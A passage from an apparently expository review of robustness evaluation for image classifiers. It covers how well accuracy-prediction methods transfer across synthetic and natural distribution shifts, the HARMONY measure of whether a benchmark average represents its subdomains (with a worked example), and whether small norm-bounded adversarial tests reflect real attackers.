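| CIFAR-10-C | Simulated corruption | 9 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
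| ImageNet-C | Simulated corruption | 4 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| TinyImageNet-C | Simulated corruption | 2 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| NICO++ | Background | 9 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| ObjectNet | Viewpoint and setting | 5 | 0.97 | 0.79 |
| iWildCam | New camera traps | 0 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| Camelyon17 | New hospital | 2 | −0.64 | 0.30 |
| CheXpert | X-rays of ill women | 1 | −0.53 | 0.05 |

A developer who had tested the agreement method only on CIFAR-10-C would trust it, but would tend to pick a worse tumour detector if they used it to choose one for a new hospital. But methods don't always work better on synthetic shifts than on natural ones. Nine methods worked on NICO++, whose photographs have real changes of background, and only two worked on the corrupted images of TinyImageNet-C. Yu and colleagues suggest that NICO++ is easier because its images change a lot while the relation between image and label changes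 little.

Spurious correlations seem to cause some of the worst failures. In CelebA, a collection of photographs of faces, most blond people in the training data are women. Models learn this and confidently classify blond men as not blond. No method for predicting accuracy was effective on that group. When Yu and colleagues predicted accuracy separately for each class in PACS, where classes have no such strong spurious correlation, five methods had average correlations between 0.64 and 0.79.

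The strength of a shift matters as well as its type. One method, which checks whether a prediction stays the same when the image is slightly altered, became less reliable on ImageNet-C as the corruption grew more severe. *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* (2023) points out that many benchmarks include a wide variety of shifts but not different degrees of each.

ODP-Bench's results look somewhat worse than they are, for two reasons. First, one method's correlations are negative on 23 of the 29 test sets, including −0.83 on CIFAR-10-C. Reversing its scores would make it useful on many of them, but it counts as a failure in the published averages. Second, some test groups are small. The CelebA group has 180 images, so a model's measured accuracy can easily be off by several points. This sampling error cannot explain correlations as strong as the −0.92 that one method had there.

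This evidence is about methods of predicting accuracy, so it doesn't show that a model's accuracy on corrupted images is uninformative. Taori and colleagues test that more directly by comparing synthetic and natural shifts. Natural test sets are also imperfect stand-ins, since a model's pretraining data may have included the same style.

### When an average represents its parts

Most robustness scores average over images, corruption types or domains. In *The Flaw of Averages*, Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025) propose a number, HARMONY, to indicate whether a benchmark's average is representative of its parts. They developed it for language models and did not test it on robustness suites.

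They group questions on which a model behaves similarly into k subdomains. Subdomain i contains a share $w_i$ of the questions, and the model's accuracy on it is $a_i$. With μ as the overall accuracy, the calculation is

$$p_i=\frac{w_i\,e^{-((a_i-\mu)/b)^2}}{\sum_j w_j\,e^{-((a_j-\mu)/b)^2}},\qquad \mathrm{HARMONY}=-\frac{1}{\log k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}p_i\log p_i .$$

A subdomain gets a large $p_i$ if it contains many questions and the model's accuracy on it is close to the average. HARMONY is the entropy of the $p_i$, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. It equals 1 when the $p_i$ are all the same and falls when a few are much larger than the rest. The width b is about 1.5 times the median distance of the $a_i$ from their median, and at least 2 percentage points.

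Four invented benchmarks with three subdomains each show what the number responds to.

| Benchmark | Shares of questions | Accuracies | Average | HARMONY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Equal | 80%, 80%, 80% | 80% | 1.00 |
| B | Equal | 90%, 80%, 40% | 70% | 0.54 |
| C | Equal | 82%, 80%, 72% | 78% | 0.54 |
| D | 90%, 5%, 5% | 80%, 80%, 80% | 80% | 0.36 |

HARMONY correctly separates A from B. But C gets the same score as B, even though accuracies differ by at most 10 points in C and by up to 50 in B, because b grows with the spread. D scores lowest even though every subdomain's accuracy equals the average. A low score can therefore mean that one subdomain is very large, even when performance is the same in all of them.

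Uzunoğlu and colleagues measured HARMONY for 36 models on 19 multiple-choice benchmarks and found that it varied widely between benchmarks. When they removed questions that were very similar to others, accuracy barely changed on benchmarks with high HARMONY, such as the reading test BoolQ, but changed substantially on some with low HARMONY, such as the medical question set PubMedQA. The comparison is uneven because they removed between 5% and 50% of the questions, with the most removed where HARMONY was lowest. Removing more questions can itself change average accuracy more, though they also checked how sensitive their results were to the share removed.

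HARMONY, a measure of how evenly a model performs, rose with model size in two model families and fell in two others. In one family, longer pretraining raised HARMONY after an initial dip while average accuracy changed only slightly, so models with similar average accuracy can differ in how evenly they perform.

The formula also works with fixed groups, so an evaluator could treat the 15 corruption types in ImageNet-C as subdomains. But with so few groups, a list of the 15 accuracies would be more useful because it shows which corruptions the model handles poorly. Uzunoğlu and colleagues recommend HARMONY as a supplement to such results.

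### Small changes and real attackers

A common objection to norm-bounded tests is that few real attackers have a reason to stay within a small ε. Someone trying to get a banned picture past a filter can crop it, recolour it or put a border around it. The picture must still show the banned content, but it doesn't have to look identical to the original, which the filter's operator has never seen.

One reply is that small changes are a minimal test. They are exactly defined, so others can check or refute a claim of robustness, and a model that fails when the picture has hardly changed is unlikely to be safe against an attacker with more freedom. The second point works if the attacker can make the small changes as well as larger ones, because giving an attacker more options never makes the model safer.

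The benchmark score is an upper bound on an image filter's accuracy against someone who uploads image files, because that person can alter any pixel. The score doesn't bound a car's accuracy in either direction when someone puts a sticker on a road sign, since that person can make a large change but can't control every pixel the car's camera records.

Even where the bound holds, it can be loose. The model with 70.7% robust accuracy in *OODRobustBench* averaged 35.8% against the six unfamiliar attacks. Robust accuracy at the usual L-infinity budget predicted accuracy under larger budgets, under L2 and under colour changes fairly well. It had almost no relation to accuracy when the attack shifted pixel positions or was limited by a learned measure of visual similarity. A high score is therefore weak evidence of security, although a low score is a good reason to distrust a model that faces such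 an attacker.

The reply is also not quite right to assume that a secure model should pass the whole test, because 727 images are invalid at 8/255. Bartoldson and colleagues propose that people identify the invalid images so that evaluators can remove them, and call for attacks that produce only valid ones. A smaller ε would presumably also help, but it would make the test easier.

The dispute matters in practice because adversarial training lowers ordinary accuracy, by about 8.5 points on ImageNet in Bunzel's matched comparison. That loss may be acceptable for an upload filter that people actively try to evade. It is harder to justify for a wildlife camera, where no one is manipulating the images and the same training lowered accuracy on unusual viewpoints. Finding out how often attackers make small, carefully computed changes would require records of attacks on deployed systems, which these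 benchmarks do not contain.
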